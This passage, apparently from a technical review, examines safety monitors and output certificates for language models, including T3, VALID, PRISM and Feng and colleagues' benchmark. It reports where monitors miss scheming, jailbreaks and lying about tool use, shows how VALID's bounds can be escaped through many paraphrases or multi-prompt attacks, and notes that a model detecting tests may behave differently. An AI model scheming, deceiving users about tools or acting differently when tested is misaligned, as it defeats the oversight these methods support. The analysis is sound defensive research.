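where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches the space near x. In one dimension it is just the slope of f, so stretching a region by a factor of two halves its density.

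If normal inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, the density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a density threshold flags the low end. If we relabel the axis with z = x², the density is divided by the slope, 2x, and becomes 1 everywhere. A density threshold then can't distinguish between inputs, and the typicality test passes them all because −log p and the entropy H are both zero. With z = x⁴, the density becomes 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and about 0.6 at x = 0.9. The threshold now flags the high end, although the inputs are the same.

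Le Lan and Dinh prove that this holds in general. A suitable relabelling can give the points almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, a relabelling can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, for instance as a standard Gaussian. Mapping the data to a familiar distribution therefore doesn't determine which points are anomalies.

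One objection is that people don't choose coordinates to make a detector fail. A good text encoder places sentences with similar meanings close together, so low density in that space might well indicate an unusual meaning. Le Lan and Dinh would accept this as prior knowledge about the task, but they want users to state and defend it. They also concede that their argument doesn't carry over directly to discrete inputs such as text, where each string has a probability rather than a density. For text, the difficulty is deciding which strings count as the same input, because a common request can be worded in so many ways that each wording has a low probability.

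The ratio of the safe density p(x) to the harmful density h(x) doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because relabelling divides both by the same determinant, which cancels. If harmful inputs in the example have density 2(1 − x), the ratio is x/(1 − x) at every point, however the axis is labelled. But computing the ratio requires h, an explicit guess at how the anomalies are distributed, so a developer who used safe data to avoid modelling harm would still have to model it.

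### What a detector cannot learn from normal data

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reach a similar conclusion about OOD detection in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is anomalous depends on the ratio of its density among anomalies to its density among normal inputs, and a model of normal inputs gives only the second density.

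They give a small example in which a better density model makes a worse detector. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a more suspicious score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correct density for normal inputs is symmetric about 0, so −2 and 2 get the same score, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives more suspicious scores to inputs further right, which is the correct ordering, and its AUROC is 0.92.

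Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to a network's features for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then deliberately made the mixture's covariance less accurate. As they did so, the mixture assigned lower likelihood to normal images but got steadily better at detecting images from other categories.

Their oracle experiment measures how much of the error no detector could remove. They extracted features of normal and anomalous images from networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier was given the correct labels, which no real detector has. If this oracle still misclassifies some held-out images, the features don't contain enough information to separate them, and a better score computed from those features won't help. On the hardest set of unfamiliar categories, the largest network they tried, pre-trained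 on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5%. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because a more flexible oracle might have found distinctions that a linear one misses.

Much of the remaining error came from not knowing which features matter. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a point's distance from the mean of the normal data, giving more weight to directions in which those data vary little. Restricting it to the directions that best separated a particular set of anomalies raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right directions without knowing which anomalies will occur.

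Typicality doesn't remove this dependence. The mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical when measured by distance from the mean, but perfectly typical when measured by the average of a point's coordinates. Li and colleagues see no general reason to prefer either measure.

### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that safe prompts occupy a fairly concentrated region of representation space and that attacks have to fall outside it. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them from public instruction datasets such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

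Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn a prompt into a point on a sphere. T3 then draws a ball around each of m reference prompts, all safe, and each of n test prompts. Each ball reaches to the prompt's kth nearest neighbour within its own set. Four features describe how the two sets overlap.

| Feature | Value for a test prompt y | Average when both sets have the same distribution |
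|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if y is inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | approaches 1 as m grows |
| Density | number of reference balls containing y, divided by km | 1/m |
| Recall | share of reference prompts inside y's ball | k/n |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt is inside y's ball, otherwise 0 | at most 1 − (1 − k/n)^m |

With three encoders, each prompt gets twelve numbers. T3 fits a model to these numbers for safe prompts and flags any prompt whose numbers are improbable under that model. One version uses a Gaussian mixture and the other a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training data.

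The averages in the table follow from symmetry. For recall, a test prompt y has n possible neighbours: the n − 1 other test prompts and one reference prompt. If all the prompts, including y, come from the same distribution, the reference prompt is equally likely to be anywhere from y's nearest neighbour to its nth nearest, so the chance that it is among the k nearest is k/n.

Ganguly and colleagues also prove that if a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the support of the safe distribution, average precision approaches 1 − α. They prove that if the supports coincide but the densities differ, average coverage is lower than it would be for safe prompts and depends on r(y), the density of safe prompts at y divided by the density of test prompts there.

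Their formula for the coverage limit, 1 − E[e^(−λkr(y))] with λ the limit of m/n, needs a correction. Take k = 1, equal numbers of test and reference prompts, and identical distributions. Coverage is then 1 if and only if y's nearest neighbour is a reference prompt, which has probability 50%, but the formula gives 63%. The error comes from treating the probability inside a ball as fixed when it is random. The correct limit is 1 − E[(1 + λr(y))^(−k)]. Coverage is still highest when the distributions match, so the qualitative conclusion holds.

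These theorems concern averages over many prompts. They show that a large enough set of harmful prompts will look different from a set of safe ones, but they do not bound the probability that a single harmful prompt passes. T3 therefore has no certificate for its miss rate.

### What the features depend on

T3 does not need a model of harm because the denominator of r(y) is the density of the test prompts. Recall and coverage therefore use the rest of the test set as a sample of the alternative. That works well on a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts, but real traffic contains very few.

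Suppose k = 5 and m = n, and a harmful prompt lies in a region where harmful prompts are 100 times as dense as safe ones. If the test set is entirely harmful, r is 0.01 and the corrected formula gives a 5% chance that coverage is 1. If only one test prompt in a thousand is harmful, r is 0.91 and the chance is 96.1%, compared with 96.9% for a safe prompt. In ordinary traffic, then, both coverage and recall would barely distinguish the harmful prompt from a safe one.

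Precision and density don't have this weakness, but they contribute less. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the error rate rose from about 1–2% to 20–35%. An operator could keep a bank of known harmful prompts and score each new prompt alongside it, but the detector would then depend on examples of harm. Ganguly and colleagues also built a version that checks replies as a language model generates them, in batches of 32. They report that this version slows generation by 6% or less, but they didn't test its accuracy.

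### The benchmark results

On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive social-media posts, Ganguly and colleagues report 2.0% false alarms at 95% detection for the SVM version. They compare this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised safety classifier that they call the best baseline. Three other baselines in their results had lower rates than DuoGuard: Google's Perspective API (51.7%) and two more safety classifiers, PolyGuard (53.2%) and a version of Llama Guard (70.0%). On another benchmark, CivilComments, Perspective had a lower rate than T3, at 14.1% against 17.2%.

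The published rates also seem to be shares of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones, rather than false alarm rates. The test set for OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals, has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, and seventeen of the eighteen published rates match whole numbers of prompts out of 600. T3's 22.17%, for example, is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to it. If the other results follow the same convention, T3 misses 2.0% of OffensEval posts at a false alarm rate of 5%. That is still a good result, but a 5% false alarm rate is a hundred times the share of production traffic that Anthropic's final classifier flagged.

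This figure appears in the table as the error rate because the two readings differ. The plain mixture in the last column is a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to one encoder's output for safe prompts. This approach is close to Bishop's original method.

| Test set | T3 with mixture, AUROC | T3 with SVM, AUROC | T3 with SVM, error rate | Plain mixture, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.73 |
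| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 17.3% | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 45.4% | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 58.5% | 0.42 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 87.6% | 0.23 |

T3 is excellent at detecting offensive posts but weak on several collections of harmful requests. On XSTest, neither version of T3 performs far above chance, while DuoGuard, which was trained on harmful examples, has an AUROC of 0.84.

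The plain mixture scored below chance on five of the six attack sets that Ganguly and colleagues used. On XSTest, it rated a harmful prompt as more normal than a safe one 77% of the time. This is the same failure as with the house numbers, and the cause may be similar. Many harmful requests are short and plainly worded, which could put them nearer the centre of the fitted distribution than long, unusual but harmless ones.

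T3 does far better than the plain mixture, but it also depends on the representation. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger encoders, the SVM version's error rate on OffensEval rose from 2% to about 40%. They cite these tests as evidence that T3's advantage comes from its method and not from the encoder, and T3 did still outperform the other density-based detectors. But the rise in errors shows the sort of dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh warned about.

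### Whether the detector measures harm or origin

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the safe ones from another. The safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, and the OffensEval items are posts on social media. A detector that only separated posts from instructions would get nearly the same score as one that recognised offensiveness. Scoring harmless posts from the same platform would have shown which of these the detector was doing, but the main tests did not include any.

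The results across languages have the same ambiguity. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to safe prompts that they describe as English, and on one benchmark of toxic prompts its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all fourteen languages. They take this as a sign that harm has the same geometric signature in every language. If the safe test prompts were also in English, the detector could have got these scores in thirteen of the languages just by separating English from other languages.

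Another benchmark, WildGuardMix, labels prompts as harmful or harmless and separately as adversarial or not. Ganguly and colleagues counted every adversarial prompt as one that should be caught, including those labelled harmless. T3 therefore got credit for flagging unusual wording whether or not the request was dangerous.

OR-Bench offers better evidence because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same collection. Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts, and its AUROC was 0.91 with the mixture and 0.93 with the SVM. So T3 detects more than which dataset a prompt came from, at least when its safe examples closely match the safe prompts it will see. Its error rate was 22% with the mixture, compared with 15% for Llama Guard, which learned from labelled examples.

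### Whether harmful prompts have to be unusual

Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts are by definition out of distribution, since they must depart from natural language to exploit a model. This is plausible for attacks that use strange strings or elaborate role-play, but much less so when someone asks for something dangerous in ordinary words. An adversary can also imitate safe inputs. The weak results on XSTest and HarmBench suggest that many harmful requests are close to harmless ones.

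Ganguly and colleagues found a more extreme case in their own tests on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the one they preferred. When they treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, T3 and every other method they tried performed at about chance. They blame the data, because the preferred replies contain a lot of profanity and the two replies in a pair may differ by a single word. They conclude that the method works when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions and fails when the regions overlap. They also say that success depends on selecting the safe examples carefully, yet their appendix lists HH-RLHF among the sources of T3's safe data.

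T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 when separating 46 prompts from an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions from safe prompts in Dolly, a general collection of instructions. The researchers take this as evidence that imitating safe content isn't enough to evade T3. However, the test was small and included no harmless student questions, so T3 may have reacted to the style of the questions rather than their harmful content.

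Ganguly and colleagues argue that all safety methods depend on their training distribution, and they suggest using T3 as a quick screen alongside a model that can reason about intent. This is reasonable, but how often the combined system missed harmful requests that look ordinary would depend mainly on the other model.

### Unfamiliar behaviour by the model itself

A benchmark from May 2026 tests such a combination under better-controlled conditions, and on a language model's behaviour as well as on prompts. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guardrail classifiers and deliberately left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. The omitted failures include jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy, scheming, and lying to the user about using software tools. This lets them measure how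 a monitor handles harms its developers didn't foresee, which is difficult with a commercial classifier whose training data may already include them.

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. A classifier built on the Gemma 2 9B model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 31.3% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over the seven kinds. They then added two measures of unfamiliarity. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activations from those of safe conversations. The other is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly.

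| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With both measures added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The additions do help. In another family of models, a small classifier with them did at least as well as one twenty times its size without them. But they barely help with deception about tools or with insecure code. Such conversations can look ordinary apart from a few words, and those words have little effect on perplexity because it averages over the whole text. Feng and colleagues also suspect that a classifier's activations lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. If so, the resulting error is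 the same irreducible error that Li and colleagues measured with their oracle.

The benchmark also shows that the false alarm rate can rise sharply when the fitted distribution of safe inputs is wrong. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the safe data brought this down to 7.6% without reducing the average catch rate. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after confirming that the inputs are harmless. This is practical for a new language, but someone has to notice and check each new kind of safe use, and 7.6% is still well above the target.

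Modelling safe inputs works best where the permitted use is narrow. When Ganguly and colleagues treated mathematics problems as safe and unrelated subjects such as philosophy, literature and cooking as anomalies, nearly every method they tried did extremely well, including those that failed on harmful prompts. Such a detector flags even a harmless recipe, because it detects departures from the topic rather than danger. That may be enough for a system with a single job. VALID, a method for certifying what a language model can output, also starts from a model of the permitted domain.

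## Bounding forbidden outputs with a model of the permitted domain

VALID's guarantee covers what a system writes rather than what users send. The operator of a health-advice chatbot can't predict every hostile prompt, but might still be able to limit the chance that the chatbot explains how to commit tax fraud, whatever anyone types. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) call this domain certification in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. In VALID, a large general model L writes each reply, and a small guide model G, trained only on permitted text, checks it.

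### Atomic and domain certificates

The operator first decides which outputs are permitted and which belong to a forbidden set F. Some outputs belong to neither, such as meaningless strings that nobody would want. To decide what belongs in F, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone has a motive to extract a text and whether it could do harm. A love poem is harmless, but the operator of a medical chatbot might still forbid it to avoid paying to generate poems for users.

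Write L(y|x) for the probability that L answers the prompt x with exactly the text y. The model has an atomic certificate ε_y for that text if

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

It has a domain certificate ε if one limit holds for every forbidden text:

L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

Both are worst-case claims about prompts, so they need no estimate of the threat distribution P. Every language model trivially satisfies them with a limit of 1, but proving a smaller limit is difficult.

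### The rejection rule

VALID combines L and G into a system M. The operator chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. Given a prompt x, M does the following:

1. L writes a candidate reply y.
2. M counts the reply's tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Call the number N.
3. M computes L(y|x) and G(y) by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the successive tokens.
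4. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, M returns y to the user.
5. Otherwise, M discards y and goes back to step 1. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The rule is a likelihood ratio test. It rejects a reply if L assigns it a much higher probability than G does, which suggests that the reply draws on something absent from the permitted text. The limit grows with N because the gap between the two models' probabilities does too. If L gives every token of a good answer a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05, the ratio doubles with each token, so a fixed limit would reject the answer if it were long enough.

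G takes only the reply y as input. The attacker controls the prompt, so nothing the attacker writes can change G(y) for a given reply.

### Why the bound holds for hostile prompts

Take any text y and any prompt x. If y fails the test in step 4, M never returns it for that prompt. If y passes, then rearranging the test gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), so L had at most that probability of writing y on a single attempt. M makes at most T attempts, and therefore

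M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side of the inequality. A hostile prompt normally works by making L more likely to write the forbidden text, but the rule blocks that text completely once L(y|x) exceeds 2^(kN) · G(y). The inequality holds even if G is a poor guide, though the limit may then be too high to be useful.

Suppose a forbidden reply has 20 tokens, G gives each a probability of 0.01, and the operator sets k = 5 and T = 1. Then G(y) is 10^−40, 2^(kN) is 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30, and the bound is 1.3 × 10^−10. Each token multiplies the bound by 2^5 × 0.01 = 0.32. If a prompt leads L to give each token a probability of 0.9, L generates this exact reply 12% of the time, and M rejects it every time. If L gives each token a probability of 0.3, the reply passes, but L generates it only about once in 30 billion samples. Allowing five attempts (T =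 5) would raise the bound to 6.3 × 10^−10.

The next table varies the guide's probability and the length of the reply, still with k = 5 and T = 1.

| Probability per token under G | Bound, 10 tokens | Bound, 20 tokens | Bound, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10^−5 | 1.3 × 10^−10 | 1.6 × 10^−20 |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 1.3 × 10^−4 | 1.8 × 10^−8 |
| 0.04 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

Doubling the guide's probability per token makes the bound for a 20-token reply about a million times weaker. Once the per-token probability exceeds 1/32, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out.

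### Results in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three permitted domains.

| Permitted domain | Large model L | Size of G (parameters) | Text treated as forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, sentences from a language benchmark, a Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other subjects |
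| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

They set k so that the rule rejected 10% of permitted samples. In all three domains, 95% of the forbidden samples then had an atomic certificate below 10^−10.

That figure sounds stronger than it is, because any exact wording of a long text is improbable. The replies in the first two domains were 128 tokens long. A model with no safeguard that gave each token a probability of 0.8 would produce that exact reply less than once in a trillion attempts. A fairer measure is how far the certificate falls below L's probability of writing the text when nobody is attacking. For the medical system, Emde and colleagues found that the certificate was lower by a median of about 24 orders of magnitude, and by at least six for 99% of the samples.

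Those samples came from datasets, and the results were less uniform for off-topic replies that L generated. With k again set for 10% false rejections, the certificate for at least a tenth of these replies was about 10^8 times L's ordinary probability or higher. When T = 1, a reply passes the test exactly when its certificate is above L's probability, so at least a tenth of the off-topic replies passed without any attack.

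The domain certificate reduces usefulness. To measure this reduction, Emde and colleagues used PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research, and counted a question as correct only if L chose the right answer and the rule accepted the benchmark's written explanation. L alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10^−5 and to 47.7% with one of 10^−10.

G had been trained on PubMedQA's training questions, which helps on that benchmark. On medical questions from MMLU, a broader exam-style benchmark, the system scored 37.1% at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10^−10. A looser threshold raised the score to 65%. Emde and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difference between the two sets of questions. G did not recognize many legitimate medical answers as medical.

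### Where the fitted distribution comes back

VALID makes no assumption about which prompts arrive, but it depends on G, a distribution fitted to permitted text. Emde and colleagues start from an ideal oracle that gives forbidden text zero probability, which would make the certificate zero. G only approximates this oracle and gives every text a nonzero probability, which the certificate multiplies by 2^(kN).

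Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an approximation does not guarantee staying close to the original. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model imitating that person gives it a probability of 1 in 200. A system that takes the action once in 200 times matches the imitator perfectly, but it is infinitely far from the person under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

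A poor Gaussian mixture can make the certified share wrong, whereas an atomic certificate is always correct for its text, however poor G is. If G mistakenly assigns a high probability to a forbidden text, that text's certificate is large. Anyone who computes the certificate will see this, so the danger lies in forbidden texts whose certificates nobody computes.

A domain certificate requires the largest atomic certificate over all of F, and nobody can list F. Emde and colleagues instead used the largest value in a dataset of forbidden replies, so their domain certificates are proved for that dataset and only estimated for F. Any error makes the estimate too low, because adding texts can't reduce a maximum. For computer science news, they used the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum because a few repetitive, meaningless strings had the highest probability under both models. Nobody is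 likely to want those strings, but excluding them means the reported figure isn't a strict limit even for the dataset.

The choice of dataset may matter a great deal. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, retested the medical guide that Emde and colleagues had released. VALID scored 31.8% on PubMedQA at a certificate of 10^−5 and 0.4% at 10^−10, compared with 66.7% and 47.7% in the original tests. This is likely because their forbidden examples also included general chatbot conversations, and a single forbidden reply to which G assigns a high probability forces a stricter threshold for all replies. When they used 1,000 real conversations from a public collection, with medical ones removed, VALID had to reject more than half of permitted answers to get any domain certificate below 1.

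### From one forbidden output to all of them

Even a domain certificate proved for every text in F would only limit the probability of each forbidden text separately, while an operator wants to know the probability that the system writes any of them. Adding up the individual limits would give a valid upper bound on that probability, but Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe F precisely.

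Suppose each token in the 20-token reply, which has a bound of 1.3 × 10^−10, could be any of three interchangeable tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under G. There would then be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, versions of the same forbidden advice, and their bounds would add up to 0.44.

The system can reach that total. Suppose a prompt leads L to give each of the three alternatives probability 0.32 at every position. Each complete version then has probability 0.32^20, exactly the limit, so M accepts them all. L therefore gives the user the forbidden advice with probability 0.96^20, or about 44%, even though every atomic certificate is correct.

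Emde and colleagues overlook this gap in one of their examples. They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year should aim for ε ≈ 10^−9. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so this limit is low enough for any one particular forbidden response. But if there are a thousand forbidden responses, each at the limit, the certificate allows about 300 a year in total.

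*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines harmful reachability as the total probability of sampling a harmful reply, up to some length, to a given prompt. Seeing a model refuse once reveals little about this probability, and it may differ greatly between two models that both refuse.

The work that inspired VALID does bound a total. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a "safe" model that never had access to a copyrighted work. If p never gives any output more than 2^k times the safe model's probability, then adding up the outputs in any set E gives

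p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(E|x)

E can contain every close paraphrase of the work. But the safe model sees the prompt here, so a user who pastes in the text and asks for it back can make the right-hand side large.

The same addition works for VALID, except that the allowance grows with length. The probability that M writes any forbidden reply of N tokens is at most 2^(kN) · T times the total probability that G assigns to all such replies. With k = 5, N = 20 and T = 1, this bound is useful only if G assigns a total probability much less than 10^−30 to all forbidden 20-token replies. In the example above, the 3.5 billion versions had a total probability of only 3.5 × 10^−31 under G, which was enough for the 44%. Sampling from G could not feasibly measure a probability that small.

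*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) bounds the total probability of unsafe outputs without a factor for length. The method uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. In each round, it draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that reply, divided by the average across all the models. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability that the system produces one is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. If each of those models writes something unsafe once in a million replies and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000.

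That guarantee needs no definition of "unsafe", but it requires safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the system mostly abstains.

To avoid throwing away whole replies, *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) blends a capable model's probabilities with a safe model's at each token, and keeps the whole reply's total divergence from the safe model within a budget. He and colleagues apply the method to copyright but propose it for any capable model that has to stay near a trusted one. Their main guarantee limits the KL divergence, which averages the log ratio over outputs, so it gives weaker protection against rare events. A budget of 10 bits still allows a 10% chance of an output from a set to which the safe model gives only 10^−30. They also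 prove a version for the stricter measure that Vyas and colleagues use. In both versions the budget is an allowance per token multiplied by the maximum length, so it grows with length as VALID's does.

Each of these bounds covers a single response to a single prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright condition of Vyas and colleagues on every prompt and still let a user recover protected text piece by piece over many prompts. VALID's theorem doesn't cover attacks spread over many prompts, since a forbidden document may consist of short replies that each look permissible.

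### Limitations of the guide model

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that one of G's main weaknesses is that it ignores the prompt, so it can't tell when a permitted sentence answers a forbidden question. For example, "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to how often a tax report is due, but not to how often to shower. Their remedy is to train L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the text G evaluates includes it.

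G also often can't distinguish a true medical statement from its opposite, so VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject but can't ensure that its advice is good. Emde and colleagues reply that G only has to recognise the domain, while L supplies the ability to do the task. In a toy task of sorting and rearranging characters, a small model trained only on permitted examples produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the general model.

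An attacker could in principle influence how G scores a reply by putting text in the prompt for L to copy. Emde and colleagues answer that the attacker learns only whether a reply passed, and that G would still assign low probability to coherent harmful content because it was trained on none. The bound still holds because it applies to the whole reply, including any copied text.

Repeated attempts also take more compute, though vetting adds little because G is far smaller than L. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the false rejections in the medical test while weakening the bound only fivefold.

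### Guides that already know the language

Zhang and colleagues blame many of VALID's errors on training G from scratch. Their method, PRISM, trains a pretrained model with about a billion parameters on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 on other subjects. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the probability of the medical answers and lowers that of the others. It scored 65.5% on PubMedQA at a certificate of 10^−5 and 45.1% at 10^−10, close to what Emde and colleagues originally reported for VALID.

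A second version, PRISM-BC, did better still, scoring 72.4% at both levels, compared with 72.5% for L alone. It was also better at distinguishing genuine medical explanations from false ones written to sound convincing, with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for VALID and 0.84 for an ordinary pretrained model. On 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories, it made no errors. VALID caught 86 of them but also rejected 17% of genuine medical answers.

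PRISM-BC does this by replacing G's probability with the score of a classifier trained to separate medical from other answers. The atomic bound still holds, because its proof works for any positive number in place of G(y). But the bound on the total no longer follows, because classifier scores, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1 over all texts. The size of the certificate also depends partly on how the scores are scaled, since the classifier's designers can make its scores for rejected texts as close to zero as they like. If the classifier mistakes a new kind of forbidden text for medicine, the bound for that text may be above 1, however small the certificates are for the texts in the test set.

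## Certificates computed by sampling from a chosen prompt distribution

VALID's guarantee holds for every prompt, but only for a system that checks each reply against a guide model. A tester who can only prompt a finished system and read its replies is limited to an average-case claim based on a random sample of prompts.

### Counting failures

1. Choose a prompt distribution Q and a judge, which is a rule, a model or a person that decides whether a reply counts as a failure.
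2. Draw n prompts independently from Q.
3. Run the system on each prompt and count the failures, x.
4. Report a confidence interval for p, the system's failure rate over Q.

The standard interval for step 4 is one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in n draws is C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 95% confidence, set α = 0.05. The upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have probability α/2:

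C(n,0)(1 − p)^n + … + C(n,x) p^x (1 − p)^(n−x) = α/2

The lower limit is the value of p at which x or more failures would have probability α/2. With five failures in 300 prompts, the best estimate of p is 1.7% and the interval runs from 0.5% to 3.8%. The method gives at least 95% confidence whatever the true p is, and it doesn't assume a bell curve.

If no prompt fails, the lower limit is zero and the sum for the upper limit has only one term. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the upper limit as 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is 1.2% for n = 300 at 95% confidence. A tester who only wants an upper limit can replace α/2 with α, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this approximation, known as the rule of three, 300 draws without a failure bound the failure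 rate near 1% at 95% confidence. Kaur's 299 prompts come from the same calculation. To bound the rate at one in a million, a tester would need about three million prompts without a failure.

The interval does not account for errors by the judge. If the judge detects only half the harmful replies, the recorded failure rate is half the true one, and 300 clean results bound the true rate at about 2% instead of 1%.

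### What the confidence level covers

As with Kaur's 299 prompts, the 95% confidence level accounts for random variation in which prompts were sampled, but not for the choice of Q. Applying the result to real use also requires the system to respond to test prompts as it would to real ones, and a model that can detect tests may not.

Some of Chaudhary and colleagues' results with Lumos illustrate how much can depend on Q. They showed simulated driving scenes to two vision-language models and certified, with 95% confidence, how often each model correctly answered questions about the scenes. They used 200 scenes per condition.

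| Question | Model | Correct at noon in clear weather | Correct at noon in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Is a building in the way? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Is a building in the way? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

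Suppose a carmaker wants a single accuracy figure for Qwen2-VL at right turns. In the sample, the model was right 83% of the time in clear weather and 6% of the time in rain. Its overall accuracy is about 75% if a tenth of the scenes in Q are rainy, and about 45% if half are. The carmaker would have to find out how often it rains from another source.

The score in this example also depends on the judge, which marked any "no" as wrong because a right turn was possible in every right-turn scene. In one failure that Chaudhary and colleagues print, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because visibility was poor. They present the low score in rain as a critical safety risk, although this error was on the side of caution.

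### Writing the distribution as a program

In Lumos, Q is a program that draws from a graph. The nodes are pieces of a scenario, such as a question, a drug or a road barrier, and the edges connect pieces that belong together. On each run, the program picks nodes at random with weights the tester sets, inserts them into a template, sends the prompt to the model and passes the reply to the judge. One program draws a drug, a disease it treats and a disease for which it is unsafe, then asks which drug fits that description. Another draws three related harmful questions and asks them in a single conversation, which passes only if all three replies are safe.

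A Lumos program can choose the next question based on the model's previous answer, so it can imitate an attacker who reacts during a conversation. However, its rule for reacting stays the same across conversations, while a real attacker can also learn between them.

The confidence interval is valid only if the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the judge and any other outside tools keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. A company that updated its judge model halfway through would invalidate the interval.

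Writing Q as a short program makes it easy to inspect. For example, an auditor can see that a barrier appears in half the scenes and object that this is too many.

### Bounding each prompt before sampling over prompts

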